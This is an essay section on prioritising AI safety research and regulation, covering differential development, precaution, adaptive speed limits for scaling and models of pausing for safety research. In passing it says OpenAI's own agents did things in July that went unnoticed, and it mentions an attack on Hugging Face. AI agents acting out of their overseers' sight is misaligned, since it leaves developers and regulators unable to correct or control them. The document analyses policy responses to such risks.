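Differential technology development means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the principle in 2002. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it further in 2022 by distinguishing three kinds of technology that a funder might want early. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies protect people from its effects, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. Scientist AI could be a safety technology or a substitute, depending on how people used it.

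For a funder who follows this principle, it is enough that a good guardrail arrives two years before very capable agents instead of two years after, even if no one can stop agents for ever. The principle also suggests comparing research directions by how they affect one another, which the other methods mostly ignore. As in the economic model of clean and dirty technology, the effect of a subsidy depends on what researchers work on next.

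The principle gives less guidance on how much benefit to give up for a better order of development, and it is hard to apply to technologies that both help and harm. Software that finds security flaws is a defensive technology if hospitals use it before criminals do, so who gets it first may matter more than when someone invents it.

Delay can also be risky. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the risk from superintelligent AI with other threats to humanity's survival and recommends differential development. McAleese guessed that building such an AI immediately would carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural threats add roughly 0.0001 percentage points a year, so on those numbers alone a delay is well worth it. McAleese adds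 that the answer would change if dangers from other technologies, such as engineered diseases, added more than one point a year and a safe AI could have prevented them.

### Caution before anyone knows the probability

The precautionary principle, on which Bengio and colleagues partly rely, has a weak and a strong form. The weak form says that uncertainty about a severe harm is no excuse for inaction, which few people would dispute. The strong form bars a developer from proceeding until it has shown that a technology is safe. This avoids having to invent a probability. But withholding a technology can also cause severe harm, for example if agents would have found a cure for a common disease, and the strong form then seems to forbid both developing the technology and withholding it. It also can't rank two research directions that are both possibly catastrophic, or two that are both harmless.

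*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), by two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more precise argument for caution. It models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. The firm can't undo the scaling, and it learns about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up risks spreading something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits.

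To see the trade-off, suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. At full scale it gives society $100 million a year if it is safe and costs society $150 million a year if it is dangerous. The firm bears only a fifth of the harm. A trial at a tenth of full scale would reveal the truth within a year, but nobody could undo the trial afterwards. Over two years, the expected results are:

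| Plan | Gain to the firm | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | $70m | −$50m |
| A trial in the first year, then full scale only if the technology is safe | $52m | $40m |
| Never release it | $0 | $0 |

The firm would go to full scale at once, and a ban would give society nothing. Limiting the firm to one-tenth scale in the first year would give society $40 million, and the firm would still make money. If laboratory research could answer the question during that year without any release, society would gain $50 million, so the research would be worth up to $10 million. This is one way to value research into a technology's dangers before deployment.

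Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a much more general result, for a regulator that doesn't know exactly what the firm will learn or how strongly it favours risk. They show that an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence arrives, gives society the best worst-case outcome. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself. When the number of possible scales is finite, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

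A cap is enough because the firm is always at least as willing as society to take risks, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it probably has a reason to worry, and society would want it to slow down too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to tax the firm when it stays below the cap or push it to go faster.

These assumptions fit AI companies fairly well, although a company unusually afraid of lawsuits might be more cautious than society would like. The regulator must also be able to observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap, which is harder. OpenAI didn't notice what its own agents were doing in July, so an outside regulator might not have noticed either. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should be. In June 2026 they judged that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because more powerful systems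 had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, and an attack like that should lower an adaptive limit.

### How much protection safety research can buy

A speed limit based on learning is worthwhile even if nobody makes the technology safer in the meantime. Many people who want to slow AI down also expect safety researchers to use the extra time to reduce the danger. Gan asks what happens if that research is less productive than they hope.

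In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator makes two promises. It will keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, and it will delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. A laboratory divides its growing computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger from every later model:

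monthly risk = risk without any safety knowledge × e^(−*S*)

In the main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, so the laboratory has 30 months with the permitted delay. The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the ceiling without safety knowledge. Researchers therefore have to halve the risk nearly six times. If they used all the laboratory's computing power, that would take at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan takes as standard, and longer if safety research were less productive:

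minimum time = 17.2 months ÷ productivity

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Minimum time for safety research | Can the regulator guarantee both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the standard value) | 17.2 months | Yes, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service |
| 0.69 | 24.9 months | Yes, but customers lose 13% |
| 0.6 | 28.7 months | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34.4 months | No |

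The policy that works at 0.69 puts all computing power into safety research for a year. Development then resumes on its original schedule, a year late. Because Gan assumes that computing power quadruples in a year, capability research then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. Safety research gets the rest, and customers get nothing for 30 months. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

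The best rule depends on how productive safety research is and how long its findings stay useful. If knowledge gained from early models keeps its value, a one-year pause works best at the start. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to pause is about nine months in, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30 percent. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can make things worse, because people live with dangerous models for longer. In that case, a rule that cut the share of computing power for capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

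Gan derives these figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements and does not claim to have estimated them from data. One of those judgements is that a good safety regime would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a year's pause, so a year reduces the risk by 35 percentage points. McAleese guessed that a year of safety research would reduce it by one point. They wrote four years apart about different circumstances, but the gap between their figures still shows how little anyone knows about the value of an extra year, on which the whole policy depends.

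The model's results also depend on the assumptions that the laboratory obeys the rules, that its computing power keeps growing during the delay, that the danger ends when development does, and that outsiders can measure the monthly risk, which nobody can do at present. Funders can still use the model to help decide what research to support. Evidence that the productivity of safety research is at least the standard value, rather than only 0.69 of it, would cut the cost to customers by two-thirds. Research on whether safety methods developed for one AI model still work on the next, stronger one would provide some of that evidence.

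### Keeping several directions alive

All these methods depend on forecasts about research, which are often wrong. Funders largely gave up on neural networks and machine translation, but both later succeeded. A funder can allow for such mistakes by supporting several directions at once.

Suppose $100 million gives either of two directions a 30 percent chance of success, and $200 million for one of them raises its chance to 40 percent. A funder with $200 million who splits the money has this chance that at least one succeeds:

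1 − 0.7² = 51%

Splitting the money between the two directions is better here because additional funding for either one brings diminishing returns, and the two fail for different reasons. If the same hidden obstacle would stop both, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 30 percent, and the funder should have backed just one. A portfolio of five projects that all build on the same company's language model is therefore less diverse than it looks.

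The argument for a portfolio comes from investing, where someone who buys ten shares can lose only what they paid. But a catastrophe caused by one research direction would harm everyone, including the people working on the other directions. So diversification is a good reason to fund many directions whose worst outcome is wasted money, but a poor reason to include one that might be disastrous. A funder could still include research on dangerous agents in a portfolio if the team kept the agents on isolated machines.

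The range of people choosing the portfolio also matters. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the safety grants that Manifund expects in 2026. If its staff share a mistaken view about which research will work, that mistake will affect a large part of the field.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, make a similar complaint about the companies that build the leading models. They trace the companies' decisions and the movement of staff between them, and conclude that a small, insular group has settled on similar designs for commercial reasons. Alternatives tended to succeed when they suited a business opportunity and to stall when they needed patience or public coordination. Fletcher and Khan recommend that public funders support neglected directions so that companies don't set the whole research agenda. They also want governments to treat independent testing of AI as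 public infrastructure.

Fletcher and Khan's list of directions to fund includes interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), resistance to attacks, better estimates of a system's own uncertainty, and "long-horizon agency" (the ability to pursue a goal over a long period). Cohen and colleagues consider long-horizon agency dangerous enough to forbid in sufficiently capable systems. It is also no longer neglected, because every leading company is trying to build agents that can work for longer. A public funder who applied Fletcher and Khan's own test would probably drop it and spend the money on the rest of the list.
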